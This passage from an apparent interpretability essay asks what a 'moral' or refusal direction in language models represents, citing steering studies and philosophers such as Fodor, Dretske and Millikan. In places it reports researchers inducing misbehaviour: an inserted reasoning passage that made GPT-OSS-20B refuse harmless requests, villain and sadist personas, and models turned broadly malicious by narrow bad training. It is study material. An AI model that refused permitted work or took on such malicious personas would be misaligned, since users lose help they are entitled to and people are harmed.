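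Measured accuracy also depends on how refusal is defined. Gondil counted partial refusals, such as declining one part of a request and helping with another. Counting only full refusals changed the accuracy of the Claude and GPT models by 15 to 32 percentage points, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%.

To show that a model uses knowledge about itself, researchers need cases where its behaviour differs from what the request alone would suggest. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) comes closer to this. It trained models to explain which role-playing instructions would change whether they refuse. On all four measures, the explanations matched the trained model's current behaviour better than the original model's behaviour, even though the training examples stayed the same as the behaviour changed. But instructions that turned an answer into a refusal were so rare in the data that the model never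 learned to predict them.

Neither study shows that a refusal direction is involved in these predictions, and the little evidence on that question is indirect. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) found a direction for introspective language in a 70-billion-parameter model, and its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only 0.063. If the refusal direction were mainly about the model itself, the two might have overlapped more. But a model could predict its own refusal without using anything that resembles introspective language.

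### Why a cause need not be a forecast

The main argument for the forecast view is that the direction comes before refusal, helps cause it and lets researchers predict it. All three can be true of something that isn't a forecast. A lit fuse comes before an explosion, causes it and lets a bystander predict it, but the fuse doesn't forecast the explosion. Similarly, when a researcher correctly predicts a refusal by probing a hidden state, the model itself may not be forecasting the refusal.

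When a user asks about a bomb, the model produces a hidden state at the word "bomb". That state raises the harm reading at the end of the request, which raises the refusal reading at the end of the prompt, which makes "Sorry" a likely first word of the reply. Changing any of these steps would change the chance of a refusal, and a researcher could use any of them to predict one. If that were enough to make a state a forecast, every state upstream of the reply would be a forecast of it, including the hidden state at the word "bomb".

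Zhao and colleagues found that adding the harm direction to harmless requests makes chatbots refuse them, just as adding the refusal direction does. If causing refusal were enough for a direction to count as forecasting it, the harm direction would forecast refusal too. The forecast view would then be true of both directions and would no longer be an alternative to the view that a direction represents harm.

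A defender could reply that language models, unlike fuses, are predictors, trained to give accurate probabilities for the next word. This is a good reply for a base model reading someone else's text, because the text can prove its prediction wrong. For example, the model might give "Sorry" a probability of 90% as a chatbot's next word, and the text might continue with a different word.

The reply is weaker when a chatbot writes its own answer. The software picks the next word using the model's probabilities, so giving "Sorry" a probability of 90% *makes* it 90% likely, and there is no independent text for the probability to match. The chatbot may still use machinery it learned while predicting other people's text. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of only 0.155 between the refusal direction and a direction built from the same kind of requests in the base model. This suggests that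 post-training built most of the refusal direction. But the base-model direction came from harmful and harmless requests, not from text in which an assistant refuses, so a direction for predicting such text could have carried over without appearing in this comparison.

The forecasting view is more plausible when the refusal is further ahead. A reasoning model can write hundreds of words before its answer, and that reasoning can change the outcome. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted a passage into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning arguing that a harmless request would assist a harmful act, the model refused all seven requests tested. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied prompts that led to refusal in some runs and compliance in others, depending on what the model wrote while reasoning. It cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times, to find where the outcome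 became settled. For such prompts, a state at the end of the prompt could be a real forecast, since the refusal is still some way off and may not happen.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found states that look like failed forecasts. In some reasoning models, a probe for refusal gave high scores through most of the reasoning on harmful requests, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. If the high scores reflected an expectation of refusing, the expectation was mistaken. But the same scores could also reflect a push towards refusal that something later outweighed, which would not be a mistake. The paper calls the score the model's "intention", which would be a third interpretation.

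A link to refusal is not enough to make the direction a forecast. The direction should also influence how the model prepares for a future refusal. For example, a model that forecasts declining the fourth step of a task might warn the user at the first. Adding the direction should also change the model's answers about its future behaviour, making it more likely to answer "yes" to "Would you refuse this?" and "no" to "Would you help with this?" Researchers need to ask both questions because a push towards negative words would produce "no" to both.

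A forecast must also be capable of being wrong. Gondil's method can test this because the model predicts its behaviour in one conversation and acts in another. When a model correctly says "Yes, I would refuse", it is answering a question, not refusing. Just before that answer, the reading along the direction should therefore be low if the direction only drives refusal and high if it forecasts refusal. False predictions are even more useful, and Llama 3.1 405B often wrongly predicted that it would refuse. Its weights are public, so researchers could take readings in both conversations. On those requests, a forecast should be high when the model makes the prediction, even though the model helps in the other conversation.

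This comparison would have to use harmless requests, because a request that seems harmful could raise the reading in both conversations without any forecast. Requests that the model declines because it lacks some ability would avoid the problem. If the direction reads high when the model correctly says that it would decline to book a table, neither harm nor an imminent refusal can explain the reading.

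## The view that it records what the current character prefers

A chatbot speaks as a character, by default a helpful assistant, and that character prefers some actions to others. On this view, a high reading on the moral direction means the current character dislikes the conduct. The default assistant dislikes fraud and cruelty, so this view usually makes the same predictions as the other four.

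If the view is correct, the reading for a text should change when the model plays a character with different preferences. When the model plays someone who despises kindness, a thank-you note should give a high reading and a threatening letter a low one. Morality, the developer's rules and the trainer's scores don't change when a user asks the model to play a villain, so a reading that changes with the character would count against the view that the direction records any of these.

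### Measuring preferences by choices

Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and let the model choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, maths problems and harmful requests. From the choices, they calculated a utility μ for each task, so that

P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ converts the difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's hidden state at the end of a prompt containing only that task. The probe's weights form a direction, the preference vector. It points towards what the model prefers, so on this view it should run roughly opposite to a moral direction, which points towards wrongness.

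On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87 on topics that were missing from the probe's training, which suggests that the probe does more than detect topics the model prefers, such as maths. The probe also did better than one trained on a separate text encoder, which represents what a text is about but makes no choices. The vector doesn't depend much on harmful requests either. When Gilg and colleagues refitted it without their dataset of harmful requests, the new direction had a cosine of 0.96 with the original.

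The probe's readings also track small changes in preference. Telling the model that it adores or hates cheese changed how often it chose tasks about cheese, and these changes correlated at 0.95 with changes in the probe's readings. In another test, researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to give the character a new interest or aversion. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma.

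The vector also separates true statements from false ones, although the researchers trained it only on tasks. The average gap was 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen, so a random true statement would score higher than a random false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen. We would expect this if the assistant prefers to say true things.

### When the model plays a villain

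For the main test, Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless tasks on the same topics. For each task, they put a response that carried it out into the model's turn and took the reading at the end of the response. The harmful versions scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones when Gemma was the default assistant, but 1.15 higher when a prompt told Gemma that it was an evil character.

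The prompt's wording might have caused this change, so the researchers gave the same conversations to the text encoder. The encoder's gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not reverse. This shift was about two fifths as large as Gemma's, which suggests that wording accounts for part of the change. A prompt for a different character, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, reduced Gemma's gap without reversing it.

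A representation of wrongness should not reverse because the speaker likes wrongdoing. Someone who enjoys cruelty can know that it is wrong. The evil character is this kind of person, since the prompt tells him that he has "no redeeming qualities" and that he knows it. He likes cruelty without thinking it good, so it doesn't help much to say that the direction represents wrongness from his point of view. The view that the direction predicts refusal doesn't easily explain the reversal either. A villain refuses fewer harmful requests, but the researchers took the reading after the response had carried out the request.

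The reversal is less general than this result suggests. It was clean only in Gemma and only at the end of the response. At the end of the user's request, and at both points in Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero without crossing it. A direction that mixed a fixed signal for wrongness with a changing signal for preference would also behave this way.

The researchers found a similar reversal for truth. When Gemma played a compulsive liar, the gap between true and false statements went from +1.9 to −1.84. But the text encoder's gap also reversed under an instruction to lie, so the wording of the prompt may explain much of Gemma's reversal.

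### How much the characters share

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the villain had its own preference vector, unrelated to the assistant's. They measured the preferences of six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and the villain, and applied the assistant's probe to Gemma's hidden states while it played each one. The villain's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, but the assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. If the probe tracked only the assistant's preferences, the second correlation should have been negative too. In every pairing of the seven characters, one character's probe had a higher correlation with the other's utilities than the two sets of utilities had with each other.

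However, the probes' readings are not a clean record of what the current character prefers. A correlation of 0.24 explains only about 6% of the variation, and the predictions also reflect the preferences of the character the probes were trained on. Across pairs of characters other than the assistant, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the preferences of the character Gemma was playing and 0.67 with those of the character used in training.

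The result also seems sensitive to the details of the method. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, tested a sadist with the same name and much the same description as the villain. The assistant's probe predicted his preferences with a correlation of −0.16, while a probe trained on a different villain reached 0.68. The earlier work used different tasks and took its readings at a different token, and either could have contributed to the difference in results.

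Results are mixed for characters produced by training. The assistant's probe transferred to 11 characters that other researchers had trained into Llama-3.1-8B. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, transfer between the assistant and the sadist was close to zero in both directions (−0.10 and +0.05). They now claim only that some preference information transfers across the prompted personas they tested. They also suggest that a smaller model might compress several characters' preferences into a shared space, while a larger one keeps them separate.

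### Steering what the model chooses

If the preference vector affects choice, adding it to the hidden states at the words of one task should make the model choose that task. Gilg and colleagues tested this in Gemma by adding the vector at one task's words and subtracting it at the other's. The chance that the model chose a given task rose from about 1% with the strongest steering against it to about 99% with the strongest steering towards it. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The assistant's vector also steered the other characters' choices, raising the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to 95% on average.

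The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, even on pairs where the model had no firm preference. The difference is probably due to the choice of layer. The earlier vector came from layer 31, and the later work found that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26.

Steering during open-ended writing gives more evidence against reading the vector as moral goodness. For the default assistant, the vector points from harmful tasks towards harmless ones, so if it represented moral goodness, adding it should make the villain kinder. Instead, the villain's average evilness rating rose from 3.1 to 4.9, while the assistant's stayed at about 1 at every steering strength.

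But Gemma can evidently choose without this vector. When the researchers removed it from the hidden states, the model made the same choice in 98 to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices. In a ten-pair pilot with Qwen, steering moved choices by only about 6 percentage points, although the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. A direction that predicts preferences accurately may therefore have little influence on them, at least when researchers steer one layer at a time.

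Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar link between emotion and choice in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, 2026). They built directions for emotions by taking differences of means over stories, and scored 64 activities by how often the model chose each one over the others. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. If these scores work like chess ratings, a 212-point gain would raise an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50% to about 77%. Across 35 emotion vectors, those that best tracked the model's preferences also changed them the most (r = 0.85).

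This suggests that general signals of good and bad feed into choice. It fits with Liga and colleagues' finding that the same attention heads support moral and non-moral evaluations, and with the value and welfare axes. But we can't tell from it whose preferences the signals reflect, because a single character made all these choices.

### Whether the preference belongs to anyone

If the model records a character's preference, we might expect the record to belong to that character. Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested something close to this in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They built a valence vector from passages about good states, such as contentment, and bad ones, such as dread. Their model then wrote short passages about two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7".

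A model stores intermediate results for each token it processes and uses them when it generates later tokens. Berg and Kaiser had the model process the finished passages again, adding the valence vector only during the passages about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The text was identical in every condition, so any difference in choice had to come from the stored results.

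In five of seven models, the model favoured the zone more as the steering became more positive. When the researchers asked which zone it would rather avoid, the effect reversed, so the steering had not just made one name easier to say. The exceptions were Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Gemma is also the model behind the clearest results on the preference vector, so the two lines of evidence support each other less directly than they seem to. (When Berg and Kaiser combined the two questions, valence had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models.)

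Berg and Kaiser then changed the passages to describe visits by someone called Maya. Steering during Maya's visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits had, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested. It also moved the model's prediction of what a third person, Sam, who had never been to either zone, would choose. When Maya and the model both visited the zones in one conversation, the model's own visits affected its choice somewhat more than Maya's did. They conclude that the valence mainly becomes a property of the place, which affects anyone's choice, rather than a record of how the model felt there.

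This fits poorly with the view that the model records a character's own preference. It fits better with a general signal that something is good, which the model uses for whichever character is choosing. But no character in the experiment had unusual tastes. If Sam loved misery, a model that represents each character's preferences should predict that he would choose the unpleasant zone, while a model that stores only a general value should still predict the pleasant one.

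Berg and Kaiser also measured the effect in versions of OLMo-2-32B saved at successive stages of training. It was nearly absent in the base model, small after the model learned to imitate example answers, and close to full strength after preference training. The valence vector hardly changed across these stages. Preference training therefore seems to connect an existing representation of good and bad to the model's choices.

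Moral directions in base models are harder for the preference view to explain. In the earlier report, a probe trained on the hidden states of the base version of Gemma predicted the finished model's preferences for new topics with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.82 using the finished model's own states. The report offers two explanations. The base model may already represent the values of the character it is writing, or it may represent complicated facts about tasks that only later come to serve as preferences. A moral direction in a base model could record a character's preference only if the first explanation is right.

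### Preference or compliance with the prompt

A prompt that describes a villain is also an instruction to behave like one, so the preference vector might track whether a response complies with the prompt rather than what the character likes.

Gilg and colleagues reply that adding the vector to a harmless task makes the villain choose that task, against his prompt. A vector for compliance should have pushed him towards the harmful task, whichever task they added it to. They also point out that they trained the probe with no persona prompt, and that it transferred to the Llama characters, whose personalities came from training. In another test, they told the model that it loved one thing and hated another, then offered it tasks that combined the two, such as a maths problem about cheese. They didn't tell it which preference should win, but the probe's output still had a correlation of 0.88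 with the model's choices.

This is good evidence against simple obedience to the persona prompt. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the vector marks a task as *the thing to do here*, because adding such a mark to a harmless task would also make the villain choose it. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out every explanation based on instruction-following or on how prominent a task is.

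Lampinen, Li and colleagues give a reason to take this idea seriously in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They built an "ethics" direction in Gemma-3-27B from yes-or-no questions about ethics. Then they told the model it was opposite day and showed it a few reversed answers to factual questions. The direction's readings reversed, so unethical answers now fell on the ethical side.

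Playing opposite day doesn't change what is wrong or make a helpful assistant like cruelty, so the reversal doesn't fit well with the idea that the direction tracks either wrongness or the character's tastes. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that it tracks which behaviour the model thinks is correct in the context. A defender of the preference view could reply that "prefers" only means "would choose", and that on opposite day the assistant would choose the reversed answer. But the view would then amount to little more than the claim that the direction tracks what the model is about to do.

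Probes for truth have the same problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many of them partly track compliance with instructions or how likely an answer is. A probe trained on examples that separate these factors from truth tracked truth better.

### A sense of wrongness that stays fixed

Even if the preference vector represents preference, the moral direction may not. Gilg and colleagues trained the preference vector on choices between tasks, not on contrasts between wrong and acceptable conduct. A model could have one direction for what its character likes and another for what is wrong, and only the first would reverse when the model plays a villain.

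The cosine between the two directions would not settle this, because the preference vectors for Gemma's seven characters predicted one another's preferences to some extent despite an average cosine of only 0.09. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that a direction for text in the assistant's voice had an average cosine of less than 0.09 with directions for separate moral concerns. This suggests that the model represents speaking as the assistant and discussing morality differently, but it doesn't show whether the moral readings would change if the assistant became a villain.

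To test this view, researchers need to build a direction from moral contrasts and track it while the model plays someone who enjoys wrongdoing. No published study seems to have done this. The opposite-day experiment comes closest, but it reversed the rules of a game without changing the character. Lampinen and colleagues also included opposite-day examples when they fitted a direction for factual truth, which made that direction keep working during the game. They did not try this for ethics, so a more stable ethics direction may exist in the same model.

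Research on truth offers a closer parallel. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted claims now known to be false, for example that light travels through an invisible ether. They placed each claim on a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Training the model on 300 in-character answers raised such claims by only 0.05 on this scale, although the model played the part convincingly. When someone challenged a false claim it had made in character, it stood by the claim 14% of the time. Role-playing through prompts also left the representation of truth almost unchanged.

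So a model can speak for a character while representing the character's beliefs as false. If wrongness works like truth, a model playing a villain would still represent cruelty as wrong while the preference vector reversed. The comparison is inexact because Darwin was sincerely mistaken, whereas the villain knows he is doing wrong. If anything, this makes the villain easier to play without changing what the model represents as wrong.

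Training that makes a model malicious might remove a sense of wrongness that survives a prompt to play a villain. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied models that became broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice. In Llama, false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators moved 0.28 towards the true end of the scale, and the model stood by its false claims 56% of the time.

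## What makes a direction about one thing and not another

Most of the evidence for the five views concerns what a reading correlates with. But a reading can correlate with something it doesn't represent. A thermometer's reading, for example, correlates with ice cream sales but represents the temperature. Philosophers have tried for decades to explain what makes a state of a human or animal mind represent one thing and not another, and their theories support different views of the moral direction.

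### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in 1987 that this leaves no room for mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. On this theory, the thought would be about cats or crumpled paper, so it would be accurate. Each apparent mistake would add another cause to the content, joined by an "or", which is why this is called the disjunction problem.

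The standard example is a frog that snaps at flies, but also at a pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. The frog is mistaken about the pellet if its brain state is about flies or food, but not if the state is about small, dark, moving things. In that case, the frog saw the pellet correctly, even though it got no food.

The same problem arises when a moral direction activates strongly on a question about killing a Python process. If the direction represents wrongness, the activation is a mistake. If it represents that the model is about to refuse, and the model does refuse, the activation is accurate. If it represents whatever activates it, no activation could be a mistake.

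Fodor's own solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to 1987, with a refined version in 1990, depends on an asymmetry between causal links. Paper triggers the thought of a cat only because cats do, but cats would still trigger it if paper didn't, so the thought is about cats. On this test, the moral direction is probably not about the developer's rules, because base models respond to wrong acts before anyone has trained them on rules. It may not be about wrongness either. Liga and colleagues moved moral verdicts with a direction built from non-moral pairs, so the response to cruelty may depend on a more general response to bad things. However, Fodor's test applies to the links as they are now, and post-training could have changed which link depends on the other.

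### Carrying information

Information theories explain representation through relations like the one by which smoke carries information about fire. Under Fred Dretske's strict 1981 definition, a state carries the information that an act is wrong only if, given the state and normal background conditions, the act is certain to be wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that nothing can carry false information in this sense, so a state that represented only the information it carried could never misrepresent. Moral directions fall well short of Dretske's standard because their readings for moral and baseline posts overlap heavily.

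An information theory is looser and requires only that a direction correlate with what it represents. Zhao and colleagues' readings correlate with harm at the last token of the request and with refusal at the last token of the prompt. In Gemma, Gilg and colleagues' preference vector correlates better with the current character's preferences than with harm. On this theory, these directions would have different contents.

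Dretske's theory doesn't help us choose between labels that fit every case equally well. It also makes representation very common, since hidden states carry information about things like sentence length and tense. The theory easily accommodates the forecast view, because it doesn't require the thing indicated to cause the state. A state can carry information about a refusal that hasn't happened yet, just as a falling barometer carries information about a coming storm.

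### What learning recruited the state to indicate

Dretske later made representation depend on a state's history as well. In this version, a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, and it acquires that function when learning puts it to use because of what it indicates. Suppose people install a doorbell because it rings only when there is a visitor. If squirrels start ringing it, the bell no longer reliably indicates a visitor, but indicating one is still its function, so it misrepresents when a squirrel rings it.

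For a language model, the recruiting process is training, which strengthens whatever improves the model's predictions. A base model learned to tell cruelty from kindness because this helped it predict what people would write next. During that training, the state could not have indicated a trainer's scores or the model's own refusals, because there were none. Dretske's theory therefore favours the view that the direction represents wrongness, or at least what people call wrong.

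Dretske used some ocean bacteria to show a difficulty with this theory. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen mud they need. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with more oxygen, which can kill them. The tiny magnets then misrepresent the water if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but they are accurate if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field.

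A model trained on text is in a similar position, because it learned about cruelty entirely through words. If its state indicates cruelty, it does so by indicating the words people use to describe cruel acts. Dretske proposed that a creature represents the distant thing, rather than a nearby sign of it, if it can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. Models can recognise an act from a blunt description, a euphemism or a description in another language, so they have many ways to detect it. Wang and colleagues' probes had learned a sign of harm instead, and often classed "How to make a bread" as harmful. But Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, which leaves each creature with a finite list of signs. The same objection applies to models, because their training also stops.

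### Consumers, producers and explanations

Ruth Millikan's theory focuses on whatever uses a state, which she calls its consumer. The later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry illustrates this with beavers. When one beaver slaps the water with its tail, others dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the splash means danger. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies the same reasoning to vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because those are the dangers each response protects against. In the frog, the consumer is the system that shoots out the tongue, and it needs food. The state therefore means frog food, and it misrepresented the pellet.

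In a model, the consumers are the later layers, which turn hidden states into a prediction. During pretraining, they succeed when they predict the next word. A pamphlet celebrating a massacre will probably continue with praise, so the right prediction depends on whether the writer disapproves rather than on whether massacres are wrong. On Millikan's theory, a base model's direction may therefore represent the attitude of whoever is speaking, which is close to the view that it records the current character's preferences. The direction could still represent wrongness if the later layers combine it with separate information about the writer's opinions.

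Karen Neander focuses on what causes the state. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It can't detect nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected it for detecting that. On her theory, the state means that something small, dark and moving is present, so the frog made no mistake about the pellet.

The layers that produce a moral reading can respond only to the text so far. That text may describe a theft or identify the character speaking, but it doesn't contain a later score or a refusal that the model has yet to write. Neander's theory therefore counts against the disapproval and forecast views, even if the reading predicts scores and refusals perfectly. It favours features of the conduct itself, such as harm or deceit, and is compatible with the reading being about the character's preferences. However, Neander offered the theory only for perception, and it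 can't cover every kind of thought, since future events don't cause present thoughts about them. A defender of the forecast view could reply that a state halfway through a network isn't a perception.

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory is the closest to what interpretability researchers do. It starts with an outcome that a system reaches across a range of inputs and conditions. Learning, natural selection or a contribution to survival must have made that outcome stable. The system's internal states represent something in the world when they correlate with it and that correlation explains how the system achieves the outcome.

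For the directions that Liga and colleagues built, the outcome is a favourable or unfavourable verdict. Information about valence, meaning general goodness and badness, would explain the model's success with cruelty, hedges and statistics, whereas information about wrongness would explain only some of it. Shea's theory therefore supports reading these directions as being about valence. It supports reading Zhao and colleagues' harm direction as being about harm, because information about harm explains how a chatbot manages to refuse requests about bombs and answer requests about cakes.

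### Two rounds of selection

Chatbots are trained in two stages, pretraining and post-training. Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that the stages have different objectives, which makes it harder to say what task a state serves. Biologists have a similar problem. Penguins' flippers evolved from forelimbs that natural selection favoured for flying, but flying is no longer their function. Some philosophers conclude that a trait's function is what recent selection favoured it for. If so, post-training determines what the direction represents, provided it acted on the direction.

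In post-training, the later layers succeed when an answer scores well. Refusing counts as a success if the scorer would have marked down a helpful answer, so Millikan's theory now favours the view that the direction represents the trainer's disapproval. Where the scores conflict with the developer's rules, the theory favours the scores, because the rules change the weights only through the scores. The answer on Neander's theory changes less, since the earlier layers still respond to the conduct described in the text.

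Berg and Kaiser's study suggests that the two answers can differ, because post-training gave their valence vector much more influence over the model's choices while hardly changing the vector itself. If moral directions behave the same way, post-training changes how the model uses a direction but not what activates it. The direction would then keep its old content on Neander's theory but have new content on Millikan's. Post-training seems to have built most of OLMo-3's refusal direction, so that direction has a simpler history.

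Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows a strange consequence of Millikan's answer. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause, and they enjoy being in it. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because it kept the kimu away from snorf, so on Millikan's theory the state means that there are no snorf here. Yet a kimu with the mutation would run to a red flag in a crowd of snorf, and might not recognise a snorf if it saw one.

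By the same reasoning, a direction could represent the trainer's disapproval in a model that cannot recognise a trainer. Millikan accepts this kind of result for the kimu, and replies that a state need not be caused by what it represents. Anyone who sides with Pietroski should say that the direction represents the conduct it responds to, and that the scores only explain why the model has that direction.

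Learning within a conversation might be a third kind of history that helps determine what a direction represents, but Harding finds it unclear whether such learning counts as a process that can stabilise a task. If it does, Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day game may have temporarily changed what the ethics direction represented. If it doesn't, the direction still represented what it had before, and its reversed readings were mistakes.

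Theories that appeal to history also imply that identical models could represent different things. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself created in a swamp by a chance collision of particles. Swampman has no history, so on the standard versions of these theories he has no thoughts about anything, which many people find hard to believe. Suppose one model was trained by rewarding its answers and another by imitating text, and both ended up with exactly the same weights. On these theories, the same direction could represent disapproval in one model and not in the other, and no experiment on the finished models could reveal the difference.

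### Theories that do without history

According to inferential-role theories, a state's content is determined by what leads to it and what follows from it. "Wrong" is connected to blame and apology. Unlike "forbidden", it can still apply to an act after someone in authority permits it. "I am about to refuse" implies something about what the speaker will do next, but nothing about what anyone else should do.

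On a theory based on use, the direction would more likely represent wrongness if adding it made a model predict blame and apologies after a cruel act but not after a lost raffle. Liga and colleagues found broader connections, which suggests that the direction represents something closer to "bad". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that theories based on use suit abstract concepts such as democracy better than theories based on information do, but that they often leave the content partly undetermined. He adds that philosophers increasingly combine the two kinds of theory.

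Davidson and David Lewis started from the whole person instead of a single state. Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. An interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that make the best overall sense of him. This requires some charity, which for Davidson means assuming that most of a person's beliefs are true.

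Suppose a chatbot condemns cruelty in conversations where nobody has asked it to do anything, and declines to help with a petition in Beijing while agreeing that petitions are harmless. An interpreter would credit it with some grasp of wrongness and, separately, with a rule about Chinese politics. A direction would get its content from its role in this pattern. A direction that mainly affects verdicts would more likely represent wrongness, and one that mainly affects choices would more likely represent the character's preferences. But this reading depends heavily on charity, and an interpreter who begins by assuming that the model's moral judgments are mostly true has nearly assumed that the model grasps wrongness.

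### When several contents fit equally well

Fodor doubted that natural selection could settle what a state represents. Suppose a frog lives where flies are the only small, dark, moving things. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful to it as snapping at small, dark, moving things. Training has the same limitation. If the harmful requests in the data were exactly the forbidden ones, the weights would change in the same way whichever property the training was meant to teach.

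*Darwin and Disjunction* replies that selection explanations do distinguish between such descriptions. Only some descriptions of what a state represents explain how it solves an animal's problem, and theories of foraging depend on this. For instance, a frog survived because it caught food, not because it caught something dark. Similarly, training discouraged an answer because it scored low, even if every low-scoring answer was also immoral.

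Often, though, the correct explanation has several steps. In one invented example, a change in antelopes' haemoglobin lets them absorb more oxygen, so they can live on higher ground, where richer pasture keeps them healthier. Natural selection favoured the change because of all these effects. Similarly, in post-training, raters dislike a helpful answer because the request is harmful, so the answer gets a low score and the weights change. On Neander's theory, the direction represents the beginning of this chain, and on Millikan's, a later point. Nicholas Agar would combine the two. He thinks the frog's state means small, dark, moving frog food, so he might say that the direction means harmful conduct that trainers mark down.

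Other philosophers accept that sometimes there is no single right answer. Bergman argues that the frog's case is tolerable because it resembles ordinary vagueness, which still leaves many answers clearly wrong. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether a base model's moral direction represents wrongness or what people call wrong, but this doesn't make all five views equally good. For example, Zhao and colleagues' harm readings stayed high when no refusal followed, which counts against treating that direction as a forecast.

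### What the word "wrong" refers to

Even if the direction represents wrongness, we can still ask what wrongness is. Richard Boyd proposed in 1988 that moral words work like "water". In 1700 nobody knew that water was H₂O, but the word already referred to H₂O, because that was the substance people were responding to when they used it. On Boyd's view, "good" likewise refers to whatever property regulates our use of the word. He suggested that this property is a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life. In a simpler example from *moral twin earth* (2011), "right" refers to maximising happiness if that is what regulates our praise.

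Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons objected to Boyd's account with a thought experiment based on an earlier one by Hilary Putnam. On Putnam's Twin Earth, the lakes contain a liquid that looks just like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. When people there say "water", they mean XYZ, so they aren't contradicting us if they say water isn't H₂O. On Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth, a different property regulates the use of "right", such as keeping to certain duties whatever the consequences. On Boyd's account, people there should mean something different by "right" than we do, just as with "water". But if they said it was right to tell a murderer the truth and we said it was wrong, we would seem to be disagreeing.

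Developers could train two language models differently, so that harm regulates one model's use of "wrong" and disobedience regulates the other's. On a simple causal account, each model's direction could be accurate, one about harm and the other about disobedience. If Horgan and Timmons are right, both models' uses of "wrong" are about wrongness, and at least one model is often mistaken.

In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen (2018) replies that the objection never applied to Boyd, whose account includes an epistemic condition on reference. For Boyd, a word refers to a property only if the property causes people to use the word and the causes also tend, over time, to make what people say with it more nearly true of that property. In a language model, this condition wouldn't exclude the disapproval view, because rewarding a model's answers could bring what it calls wrong closer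 and closer to what its trainers mark down.

According to *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), answering the semantic question would still leave a practical one. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth might know all about what is right and all about what its people call "right", and still have to decide which to act on. A developer who learned exactly what a model's direction refers to would likewise have to decide whether to steer with it.

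A model might not need any contact with wrongness to refer to it. We can refer to Napoleon without having met him because people who had met him passed his name down to us through other speakers. Chalmers thinks language models arguably inherit the meanings of human words, and cites Mandelkern and Linzen. According to Harding, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models belong to the right kind of linguistic community because of the tasks they perform.

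This may well be true of the word "wrong" when a model writes it, but the direction is not a word that anyone passed on. A court reporter might use "guilty" correctly but decide whom to call guilty by watching the judge's face. The word would still refer to guilt, even though the mental state behind the reporter's choice of word follows the judge's expression. A model could likewise use "wrong" with its ordinary meaning, guided by a direction that represents low scores.

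If the direction did inherit the word's meaning, that would solve a problem for several theories of mental representation. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories like those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan cannot easily allow for a state that is mistaken in the same way every time. For example, BERT's moral direction gave "eating meat" a negative score. If eating meat is permissible, we would like to call this a mistake. But if the texts BERT learned from consistently condemned it, these theories might count the score as an accurate record of what those texts condemn. If the direction instead means what "wrong" means in English, the score can be mistaken even if BERT gives it every time.

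### Criteria for language models

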